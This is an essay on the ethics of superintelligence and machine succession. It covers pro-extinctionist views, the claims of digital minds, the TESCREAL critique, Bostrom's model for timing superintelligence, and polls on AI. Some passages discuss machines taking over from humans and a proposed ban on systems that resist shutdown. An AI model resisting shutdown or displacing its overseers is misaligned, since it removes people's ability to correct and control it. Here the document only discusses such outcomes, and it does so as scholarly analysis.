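Some people would be content for machines to take over entirely. Moravec wrote that robots would seek their own fortunes while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, said in a 2023 talk that "we should not resist succession". In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark recalls Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, defending digital life as the "natural and desirable next step in the cosmic evolution". The philosopher Derek Shiller went further in *In Defense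 of Artificial Replacement* (2017), arguing that if people could build artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, "we should engineer our extinction" and leave them the planet's resources.

The philosopher Émile Torres calls such views pro-extinctionist. Torres used to be a longtermist, someone who thinks effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. They now argue that many people who say they want to prevent human extinction would not mind it much. Bostrom's 2013 definition of an existential risk, for example, includes threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would not be extinct if machines that people had built carried on after the last human died. Torres is right about the definition, though someone can use it without wanting humans to disappear.

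The case for replacing humans with machines is easiest to accept when nobody gets hurt. Suppose people have fewer children over time, and the last humans live long, comfortable lives among machines that are conscious, kind and far happier than any human has been. Nobody dies early, and the machines that come afterwards have better lives than human descendants would have had. Few parents think it is tragic when their children surpass them. If it is good to leave the world to happier descendants, it is hard to say why those descendants must be biological.

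A lot depends on whether the machines are conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a dazzling society with nobody to enjoy it, and called it "a Disneyland without children". If people made way for machines that felt nothing, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. A gentle handover, in which the machines wait for the last human to die of old age, also seems unlikely, because machines that had surpassed people would have no need to wait. Even if they did, many people want someone to carry on their languages, songs and jokes. Bernard Williams thought that humans need no further justification for siding with humans when someone proposes to replace them.

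### What digital minds could claim

Conscious machines might have a strong claim to most of the world's resources. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), a draft of a chapter published in 2021, uses "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. Nozick had earlier imagined such a being, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism. Utilitarians want as much total well-being as possible, so they would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it.

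Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries on each of the main theories of well-being. They might need little energy to run. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month runs ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 months of life instead of one. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people and so fit many years of experience into a single year.

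A hedonist might care most about how good the lives of engineered minds could feel. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few seconds in a fire, whereas no single meal matters that much. Engineers could correct this imbalance in the minds they build. A preference theorist might care more that engineers could build minds with wishes that are very easy to grant, such as a wish that someone press a certain red button at least once. An objective-list theorist might be more impressed by minds that could keep up more and deeper friendships than any human can.

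Digital minds' ability to copy themselves would cause the most trouble for ordinary politics. Suppose a country pays each of its ten million people a basic income of $2,000 a month. Digital minds then become equal citizens and copy themselves until there are ten billion of them. The same budget now gives everyone about $2 a month, which might support a digital mind but would leave a human to starve. The digital minds also have a thousand times as many votes as the humans.

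Shulman and Bostrom say that, on a simple utilitarian view, people who shared the world with such minds should hand over everything and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. Agar concludes that humans have reason not to create beings with claims like these. Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people" could support Agar, since it implies that nobody owes possible minds their existence. Taken strictly, though, the same principle gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born.

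Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. A utilitarian should find this about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything themselves, because the economy would be so much larger. If the economy were a million times the size of today's, humanity's 0.01 percent would be a hundred times what all of humanity has now.

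This is a good reply to Shiller, because human extinction would give the machines only the last ten-thousandth. A strict utilitarian can answer that a ten-thousandth of an enormous total is still a great deal of happiness. But anyone even slightly unsure of utilitarianism has little reason to insist on that last ten-thousandth.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the argument does not distinguish a single digital mind that outweighs a human from many that do so collectively. If digital minds outweigh humans only because there are so many of them, a limit on copying would solve much of the problem. Shulman and Bostrom think such a limit could be fair, since people would surely restrict their own reproduction if anyone could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste. But a limit would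 not help against one mind that gained a million times as much as a human from the same electricity.

The compromise would also have to survive after humans became a tiny minority with little influence. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve it. They compare humans to other minorities that are expensive to protect, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. They also ask whether it would be wrong to design minds to consent to the compromise. Like the contentment of Mond's citizens, such consent would be weak evidence that the compromise was fair.

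### The charge of eugenics

Other critics worry more about which humans would benefit. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal First Monday in 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists look forward to settling space and to new kinds of mind, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists belong to a community founded by Yudkowsky that tries to improve people's reasoning, and effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres and Gebru coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the magazine.

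Gebru and Torres argue that these movements grew out of Anglo-American eugenics and now provide much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could handle any intellectual task. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises their paper, which distinguishes two waves of eugenics. In the first, governments tried to control who had children, sometimes by forced sterilisation. In the second, which began late in the twentieth century, supporters looked to genetic technology and left the choice to parents. Gebru and Torres think that old prejudices about race, class and disability survived the change. As a result, they say, the industry builds systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power, while talking about safety and benefiting humanity.

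There is some evidence that transhumanism has roots in eugenics. Julian Huxley, Aldous's brother, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society. In 2002, Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less talented people might have more children, among existential risks, although he expected genetic engineering to arrive before these pressures mattered.

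Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, replies that the label treats people who disagree as one movement. (The article appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism.) Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it leads to deaths. Brennan concedes that both men assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to shape the future. Outsiders would notice these shared assumptions, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much American Republicans and Democrats have in common. So the label can help outsiders follow the conversation. But plenty of effective altruists accept some of these premises, buy malaria nets and don't want to become posthuman.

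An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics", but he also gave statisticians the idea of correlation, which they still use. The history of eugenics is more useful as a warning. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people because officials were sure they knew which sorts of people there should be more of. Pearce and Bostrom want individuals and parents to choose, which removes most of the compulsion. But parents would still choose for their children, and the people who design the choices may not have asked deaf adults whether deafness needs a cure.

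### Who would own the machines

Gebru and Torres's claim about concentrated power does not depend on their historical account. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, mockingly puts the price of AGI at seven trillion dollars, a figure it attributes to Altman. Few organisations could raise even a small part of that, and those that did would expect to own the result.

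Ownership would matter more if nobody needed workers, because people without wages, machines, land or shares would depend on what owners or governments gave them. Federal Reserve figures show that the richest tenth of American households hold roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households own. A Kenyan with no shares would be in a worse position than an American with none, because her government could not easily tax a company in California.

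Abundance would at least make generosity cheap, since a ten-thousandth of an enormous economy could keep eight billion people in comfort, as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. But rich countries could already end most extreme poverty for a small fraction of their income and haven't, so we can't assume that people will share just because it costs them little. Some things, such as beachfront land and political power, could also remain scarce even if machines were plentiful.

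Giving up the technology would leave people out too. Torres has called for technological innovation to slow down or stop completely. Brennan answers that for most of history only about half of children reached age 15, compared with 96 percent today, and that many disabled people need technology to stay alive. This is a strong objection to stopping all innovation, but a weaker one to Gebru and Torres's proposal in the 2024 paper that researchers build systems for specific tasks whose safety they can test.

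### When the end is perfect

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper compared piecemeal reformers, who look for the worst evils and try to remove them one at a time, with utopian engineers, who design an ideal society and then try to build it. Popper thought that utopian engineering leads to violence even when its followers are kind. He argued that no experiment can prove which ideal is right, so people who want a different one must be won over or crushed. The work also takes longer than a lifetime and causes a lot of suffering, and the next generation may not want what its parents suffered for. Meanwhile, the leaders learn to ignore complaints, including those that would have shown them their mistakes.

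In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), Isaiah Berlin warned that the hope of a perfect society can be used to justify any sacrifice. People who believe they can make humanity just, happy and creative for ever may conclude that for such an omelette there is "surely no limit to the number of eggs that should be broken". In practice, he thought, people go on being sacrificed and the perfect society never arrives.

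The reasoning is simple arithmetic. Suppose an action requires a sacrifice *C* and raises the chance of a paradise worth *V* by *p*. The action seems worth taking if *pV* is greater than *C*, so if *V* has no upper limit, a large enough *V* will justify any sacrifice. In 2013, Bostrom estimated that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, would then be worth at least a hundred million lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom recalls writing in 2016 that he would feel extremely uneasy if politicians took this calculation literally.

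Torres asks "what exactly is off the table" if the end is paradise. Brennan replies that philosophers in these movements mostly treat such calculations as paradoxes to solve, and that large effective altruist funders spend money on people alive today as well as on the future. But Brennan admits that a principled place to stop is difficult to find. Popper's and Berlin's worry therefore applies to the reasoning, even if few of the people who discuss it act on it.

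Popper's argument applies more to some hopeful accounts of the future than to others. A cure for malaria is the kind of change a piecemeal reformer wants, and so is much of what Amodei describes. Popper would have objected more to a single step that nobody could reverse or correct.

### Forty years against fourteen hundred

Berlin was thinking of people who sacrifice the living for the sake of the future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers whether to build superintelligence, counting only the interests of people alive now. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

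He assumes that the average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is roughly a global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of just over 30. He then supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in a given year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for about 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

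(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* can be as high as 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The arithmetic is correct, and assuming 50 years left instead of 40 would lower the limit only to 96 percent. The other assumptions matter much more. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent. If people care 3 percent less about each later year, which Bostrom calls the medium rate, the limit for 1,400 years falls from 97 to about 44 percent. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the limit rises to about 72 percent.

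The comparison also assumes that the only choice is between now and never. In his next model, Bostrom lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Call the present yearly death rate *m*₀ (1/40), the later one *m*₁ (1/1,400) and the rate at which research reduces the risk *r*. Without discounting, his formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). Some results look like this:

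| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | About 9 years |
| 20% | 10% | About 7 years |
| 50% | 3% | About 4 years |

The second row shows why launching can be the best choice in the model despite such large risks. When the risk is 32 percent, another year of research reduces it by about 1.6 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and about two-thirds of them would have survived a launch, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel out. Launching after nine years gives people an average of about 774 more years. If they waited 76 years for the risk to fall to 1 percent, the average would be about 240, because 85 percent of them would have died in the meantime.

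In Bostrom's later models, it is often best to pause for months or a few years just before launch. Researchers could then study the finished system, and could probably make it safer much faster than before it existed. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the launch date should depend on how the system does in safety tests rather than be fixed in advance.

The best date also differs from person to person. Under the simple comparison, with the same 3 percent discounting and no improvement in quality of life, someone with eight years left should accept a risk of about 80 percent, but a child with 75 years left only about 29 percent. People who are sick or poor also have less to lose, so Bostrom infers that a society that gives priority to the worst off should move faster.

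He cautions that nobody controls the date, and that a badly designed pause could drive the work underground, hand it to the military or become a permanent ban. He also says that a much longer wait would be sensible if there were an effective treatment for ageing that did not need superintelligence, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### What the comparison leaves out

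Haggstrom complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which surgeons seek from their patients before operating. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before superintelligence is built, though he would not require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. Haggstrom is 58, so Bostrom's model gives him more reason to hurry than it gives most people.

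Bostrom could answer that not everyone has consented to delay either. A woman dying of cancer may want to take the risk, and a treaty against superintelligence would prevent her from taking it. That is a real harm, but forcing the risk on people is worse. A doctor who cannot treat her because other people object has not wronged her as badly as one who operates on her by force. Even if a majority voted to build superintelligence, they would be forcing the risk on everyone who voted no. Societies also impose risks on unwilling people when they allow cars or power stations, but those risks are thousands of times smaller.

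The calculation also counts only expected years of life. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could stand for the expected share of people who die. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies therefore scores the same as a plan that certainly kills 97 percent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would accept the second plan. Bostrom could fairly object that it involves deliberate killing and leaves people very unequal, but then more matters than expected years. In one way the gamble is worse than the plan, because if it fails, nobody is left to have children.

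The largest omission is the interests of future generations, which Bostrom leaves for later work. Haggstrom finds this infuriating from someone who made his name by defending them, and suspects that Bostrom will be able to disown the conclusion whenever anyone objects to it. This is a little harsh, since the subtitle mentions "existing people" and philosophers often work out one view at a time. But the omission makes a big difference to the answer. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, people now alive could give up a tenth of their expected 774 years for the sake of later generations and wait about 22 years instead of nine. The risk at launch would then be 16 percent instead of 32.

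Bostrom's comparison leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the machines. It also assumes that everyone gets the medicine. If only a tenth of people got it, and the rest still had 40 years to live, the average gain would justify a risk of at most 77 percent. For anyone in the other nine-tenths, no risk would be worth taking, because the launch could shorten their life but not lengthen it.

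## Do people want such futures, and does their reluctance count?

Haggstrom wanted a solid majority of the world's people to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. No one has polled the world on this, but psychologists have asked people in many countries how much health, happiness and intelligence they would choose if they could have any amount, and pollsters have asked Americans whether superintelligence should be built. These questions are separate, because someone who wants a cure for ageing may still refuse to risk being killed by superintelligence, and someone who would accept that risk may not want to live to 300.

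### How much of a good thing people ask for

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, first surveyed 2,392 people in Australia, Chile, China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Peru, Russia and the United States. They then repeated the survey in 27 countries and kept the 5,650 people who passed an attention check. All participants belonged to online panels, and those in the first survey were better educated than average.

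The intelligence question was "If you could choose your level of intelligence, what level would you choose?" Participants saw a diagram of IQ scores, with 100 marked as average and 160 as exceptionally gifted, and could write any number. They gave their ideal lifespan twice, once for if they aged normally and once for if a magic pill gave them eternal youth, and could write "Forever". For health, freedom, pleasure, self-esteem and happiness, they picked a point from 0 to 100. On the happiness scale, 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever".

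Most people did not ask for the maximum. On scales from 0 to 100, average answers were mostly between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of participants wanted perfect health, but fewer than a tenth wanted perfect happiness. The mean ideal IQ was about 123, after the researchers capped a few enormous answers. The median ideal lifespan was 90 with normal ageing and only 120 with eternal youth, though 29 percent wanted to live forever.

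In both studies, as the researchers had predicted, people asked for less in what they call holistic cultures, those shaped mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. These traditions teach that good and bad occur together and keep giving way to each other, so wanting only the good makes little sense.

| Ideal | Holistic cultures | Other cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespan with normal ageing (median, both studies) | 85 | 90 |
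| Lifespan with eternal youth (median, both studies) | 100 | 150 |
| IQ (mean, first study) | 118 | 127 |
| IQ (mean, second study) | 125 | 128 |
| Average of the five 0–100 scales (second study) | 72 | 78 |

People in some Asian countries tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which might explain the last row but can't explain the lifespans, because participants wrote those in themselves. People in the mainly Christian Philippines and mainly Muslim Indonesia also gave some of the highest ideals in the second study. When participants described an ideal society instead of an ideal life, the two groups hardly differed.

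The figures for single countries are much less reliable. With eternal youth, the median answer in China fell from 199.5 years in the first study, the highest of the nine places, to 120 in the second. Peru's rose from 150 to 500. This is probably because some people wrote "Forever" and many others wrote an ordinary old age, so a few extra answers on either side could move the median by centuries.

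These answers show less opposition to utopia than they seem to. IQ compares people with one another, so someone who wrote 130 may have wanted to be cleverer than most people without wanting humanity to stop there. The scale cannot express a posthuman's abilities. The lifespan question had no such limit, and 120 is a strangely low answer from someone who would still be young at that age. But the question did not specify whether friends and family could take the pill too, and a person who imagined outliving all of them might well have chosen a shorter life. The answers on happiness are harder for Pearce to explain away. He could reply that people overrate sadness because they have never lived without it, but many probably thought that someone who could never be sad could not mourn a friend.

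### Longer lives and uploaded minds

In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Only 38 percent said yes, and 56 percent said no. Yet 68 percent thought that most other people would want the treatments. Some who declined may have thought that wanting more life sounded greedy, as Bostrom suspected of people who said they did not want to reach 100. Others may have imagined spending the extra forty years in a nursing home.

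Some people who say no to a hypothetical future may mean only that it is impossible. A commenter on the LessWrong post *my hobby running deranged surveys* reports knowing many people who cannot say yes to a hypothetical question if they believe the scenario is impossible. When these people say no to living forever, they mean that nothing can exist forever.

There is much less research on uploading. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues (2018) told participants about a scientist who transfers his mind to a computer, and asked them to judge the act morally. People who knew a lot of science fiction approved more, and people who were easily disgusted by unusual sexual behaviour condemned it more. Such disgust has little to do with whether the scientist survives or enjoys his new life, so it is poor evidence about either. Familiarity with science fiction is not much better evidence, since reading about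 uploading is not experience of it. The participants were also judging someone else's choice, which they could approve of without wanting to make it themselves.

### What the polls on superintelligence ask

Several recent American polls come from groups with a position to defend. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults by its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of such systems. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, based *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) on its own poll. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm.

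According to Idaho Business Review's *Americans hold favorable views on AI benefits despite concerns* (2026), Build American AI, which is funded mainly by industry figures such as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, commissioned a poll and concluded that the public is "quite optimistic" about AI's benefits.

News organisations and universities have less to gain from a particular answer. The Los Angeles Times's *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026) gives results from an academic survey.

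| Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | When to develop superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% standards; 14% no regulation |
| Wisconsin, July 2026 | Whether creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits | 49.5% disagreed |
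| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support; 25% oppose |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad; 42% good |

The independent polls show plenty of unease, so the campaigners did not invent it. Answers about what should be done depend more on the question asked. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down instead, partly because they hoped for medical breakthroughs and wanted to stay ahead of China. Data for Progress found two-thirds support for a permanent ban, but it asked about a bill against superintelligence, while CBS asked about AI in general. The bill's sponsors want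 to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Common Dreams says the ban covers systems that surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. A voter could support that ban and still welcome a superintelligence that did not resist being shut down.

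Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported on a 2023 poll, also commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, in which 63 percent of voters already said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. But much of the opposition seems conditional. When the Future of Life Institute asked about "expert-level" AI, 17 percent said that nobody should ever develop it, while 40 percent wanted a halt only until it was proven safe and controllable.

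These polls therefore mostly measure how people see the risks of AI. No pollster asked whether people would like to live in a future where everything had gone well, though a few answers bear on that question. In the ABC poll, 62 percent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, which could happen even if the AI were perfectly safe. The Future of Life Institute found that human enfeeblement was among the most common reasons for not building advanced AI, along with extinction and the concentration of power. Some of the reluctance would probably remain even if engineers proved that advanced AI would kill nobody.

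### Why descriptions of utopia put readers off

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, came closer to asking whether people would want to live in a utopia. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky (2021) reports that he collected the most appealing descriptions he could find, wrote some himself and asked several hundred people to rate them. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5. The highest-rated one described a rich, technologically advanced world in which people could do whatever they wanted as long as they did not interfere with anyone else. His description of a government-centred utopia rated very poorly, although most respondents were on the political left.

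People still had doubts about the winning description, even though it ended by saying that everyone felt happy, wealthy and fulfilled, with strong friendships. Single features did much better. Karnofsky reports in *Visualizing Utopia* that "no one goes hungry" and "there is no violent conflict" each scored at least 4.5.

Karnofsky thinks descriptions of utopias tend to sound dull, because they leave out conflict, and homogeneous, because a writer who gives details has to choose particular ways of living. They also sound alien, because readers notice the absence of things they value in their present lives but cannot easily name. His example is *Walden Two* (1948), a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner in which people work four hours a day and spend the rest on art, chess and tennis. Each feature sounds like an improvement on most people's lives, but when Karnofsky pictures the whole, he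 sees fake smiles and feels a vague pressure not to complain. A writer can avoid this by promising only freedom and choice, but then readers have nothing to picture.

George Orwell explained the dullness in an essay published under the name John Freeman (1943), now often reprinted as *Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun*. He thought people could not describe happiness, and perhaps could not imagine it, except by contrast. The Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* are convincingly happy because for once they have enough to eat. In the Middle Ages, people sang about spring because it brought fresh meat and green vegetables after months of salt pork. Orwell found the noble horses in *Gulliver's Travels*, who have no quarrels or passions, dreary by comparison, and he thought nobody wants to spend long in heaven as Christians usually describe it. He compared the inventors of utopias to a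 man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache.

Someone who has been free of toothache for years rarely thinks about it, so Orwell is right that its absence will not keep her happy. But she is still better off than someone with a toothache. Orwell wanted a world in which Tiny Tim's tuberculous leg would be unthinkable, and did not conclude that people should keep their miseries for the sake of contrast. He thought socialists should aim at human brotherhood and let happiness follow if it would. Contrast also need not come from misery. Pearce's plan keeps the difference between better and worse feelings, and a climber can get all the contrast she needs from warming up after a cold day on a safe mountain.

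Readers may also distrust utopias because they have heard such promises before. Tomasik (2017), a writer on reducing suffering, argues that nothing in life has matched its ideal. People might once have expected democracy to end tyranny, but money and connections still distort politics. The internet was supposed to make everyone wiser, but it also brought malware and echo chambers. A utopia would be the first thing to live up to its description, so he considers the promise of one an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary arguments. He also thinks abundance would not be enough, because middle-class people with plenty still bully, envy and insult one another.

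This is a good reason to doubt that the future will be perfect, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will be much better than the present. Tomasik thinks democracy is plausibly better than the alternatives people have tried. A world that had cured cancer and ended hunger could still be a very good place to live, even if it disappointed its planners as badly as democracy did. His argument is also about what is likely to happen. If a reader rejects a description of a future world because she does not believe it, she has not said whether that world would be good.

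### The reversal test

Even people who believe the description of such a future may dislike that future just because it is different. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to check for this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks it would be bad to raise a quantity such as human intelligence, Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would be good to lower it. If she says that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present level is at or near the best one available. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so she should give a reason for believing it. If she cannot, they suspect status quo bias, which also affects choices about the experience machine.

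For example, hardly anyone wants to put a chemical in the water that would make everybody slightly less intelligent. People who also oppose a safe treatment that would make everybody slightly more intelligent need to explain what is special about an average IQ of 100. They may have a good explanation, so the test does not show that they are wrong.

Bostrom and Ord added a second version, the double reversal test. In their example, a poison that nobody can remove from the water supply will slowly damage everyone's intelligence. Doctors offer a safe therapy that raises intelligence just enough to make up for the damage, and almost everyone would accept it. Years later the poison disappears, so people will become more intelligent than they have ever been. If that would be bad, people should want to put the poison back or undo the therapy. Few would, which suggests that they do not really think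 greater intelligence is bad.

Someone who refuses to put the poison back might only be following a rule against poisoning people. A small change to the story avoids this problem. If the therapy were instead a tablet that everyone takes once a year, people could return to their old level of intelligence after the poison has gone by no longer taking it. Someone who would keep taking the tablets has accepted a higher level of intelligence, so her earlier objection was probably to the change and not to the level.

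Most of Hornsey's participants would pass the simple test, because they wanted more intelligence and longer lives than people have now. They might still be asked why they stopped where they did. Someone who wants 120 years of youth but not 240 thinks the best lifespan happens to be about as long as the longest on record, and she may just have chosen a familiar number. But people do not seem to be adding a little to their own country's average. In the second study, South Africans and Britons both gave a median of 90 years with normal ageing, although South Africans could expect to live some fifteen years less. Perhaps both groups were thinking of the oldest healthy people they had met.

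### Reasons that can meet the test

People can have good reasons to think that the present level of human intelligence is best, or that it is best to stay there. One reason is that they may be adapted to it. Evolution has adjusted body temperature so finely that a few degrees either way can kill, and it might have adjusted intelligence too. But evolution selects for having children who survive, not for good lives, and conditions have changed. Larger brains need more food and make childbirth more dangerous, which mattered more before supermarkets and caesarean sections. Adaptation is a better reason when it means that people have arranged their lives around roughly their present abilities, including their schools, jokes and friendships. Agar's objection to radical enhancement draws on attachments like these. This reason is weaker if everyone changes together and has time to rearrange their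 lives.

The change itself can also do more harm than good. Suppose people rate each year of their lives out of 100, and becoming more intelligent would make the first ten years 10 points worse, while they relearned their jobs and got used to one another, and every later year 2 points better. They would lose 100 points and need another fifty years to make up the loss. A 60-year-old with an ordinary lifespan would be right to refuse, while her granddaughter might benefit. Someone who could expect to live for 1,400 years would hardly notice the loss. So the harms of transition can justify reluctance among people alive today without counting against the lives of those born afterwards.

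Most people in the polls seem to be reluctant because of the risk. Someone who opposes superintelligence because it might kill everyone is not claiming that present levels of intelligence are ideal, so Bostrom and Ord's test gives no ground for accusing her of bias. They would point out that leaving things as they are is also risky, and that unexpected effects can be good. That is a fair reply when a change is small and reversible, because people can keep the good effects and undo the bad ones, but it is a poor reply about superintelligence, which might leave them no chance to try again.

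The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a different kind of reason in his essay *Rescuing Conservatism*. He thought that people should often keep something valuable even if they could replace it with something slightly better. Parents would not exchange their daughter for a more talented child, and nobody thinks this makes them biased. Jacob Nebel has argued that a preference for the status quo can be rational for this reason. This helps explain why people might resist losing a particular friendship, language or valley to a better substitute. It is a weaker reason to keep the average IQ at 100, since people are not attached to the average itself, although they do love others whom a large enough change might replace.

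The test also works best when only one thing changes. Bostrom's deep utopia would change work, parenting, ageing and human desires together, and someone could welcome each change alone but fear the combination. Karnofsky thinks it is "entirely justified" to resist a very different world if you haven't reached it through smaller steps. Many things about modern life would horrify a visitor from three hundred years ago, but someone who had lived through the changes one at a time might feel fine about them. Small steps can mislead people too, as they misled Ruth at the clinic. Still, if people can stop and go back, their experience along the way is better evidence than anyone's reaction to a description.

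### Refusals that count even when they are mistaken

Reluctance is stronger evidence when people can say what they would lose and know that thing well. A widow who does not want her grief removed knows a good deal about grief and about her husband. Someone who says that life at 300 would be empty has weaker grounds, because they don't know what being 300 is like. If a man shudders at uploading because it seems unclean, his reaction is better evidence about him than about uploading.

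People's refusal of a utopia can count even when it is poor evidence about whether life there would be good. A surgeon, similarly, has to respect a patient's refusal that rests on a superstition. If a majority rejected superintelligence because of a film about killer robots, that would be no reason to think less of life in utopia, but it would still give engineers a strong reason not to build it. A majority can refuse a risk to itself, but it has a much weaker claim to forbid a treatment for ageing that endangers only the volunteers who take it.

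## Can one future be good for everyone when people disagree?

People who disagree about a treatment for ageing can each decide for themselves, but everyone has to live with the same answer to some questions, such as how many people the universe should contain or whether anyone may own a conscious machine. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that a world could be free, rich and happy and still lose most of its potential value by getting such answers wrong.

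Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live on Earth or beyond it. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and can choose among many cultures. People bargain instead of going to war, nature has recovered, and hardly any animals or machines suffer. This description is close to the one Karnofsky's respondents liked best, and many readers would accept it at once.

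### What could be wrong with it

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on most moral views a catastrophe is already under way, but people disagree about what it is. For an opponent of abortion, it is the more than 70 million abortions a year; for a cosmopolitan, it is the millions of children who die of preventable diseases; and for many religious believers, it is that most people follow the wrong faith or none. In the past, even the victims of great wrongs did not always recognise them as wrong. So the inhabitants of a happy world could approve of it and still be overlooking something terrible.

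A utopia might have the wrong number of people. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's well-being. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its well-being exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level subtracts value. Suppose a civilisation can support either 100 billion people with a well-being of 100 each or 10 trillion people with a well-being of 2 each. On the total view, the larger population is better, with a value of 20 trillion compared with 10 trillion. On a critical-level view with a level of 5, the smaller population is better, with a value of 9.5 trillion compared with minus 30 trillion. Whichever population the civilisation chooses, it will have made an enormous mistake according to one of the two views.

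The future could also go badly if society gets the legal status of digital minds wrong. If people own them as they now own software, the minds may have much worse lives than they could have had, even if they never suffer. If they get full voting rights, they could soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. Disagreement about well-being creates a similar problem. A civilisation full of playwrights would waste resources if hedonists are right, and one full of blissful beings without friends or knowledge would waste them if objective-list theorists are right.

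The last example is space. Almost all the resources people could ever use lie outside the solar system, and somebody has to decide who gets them. If the first person to reach a star can claim it, a few people may end up with most of the stars. If everyone alive gets an equal share, many shares will go to people who squander them. Some environmentalists would want people to leave most of the cosmos alone, but anyone who thinks flourishing lives make the universe better would see that as an immense waste.

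### Measuring a future by a gamble

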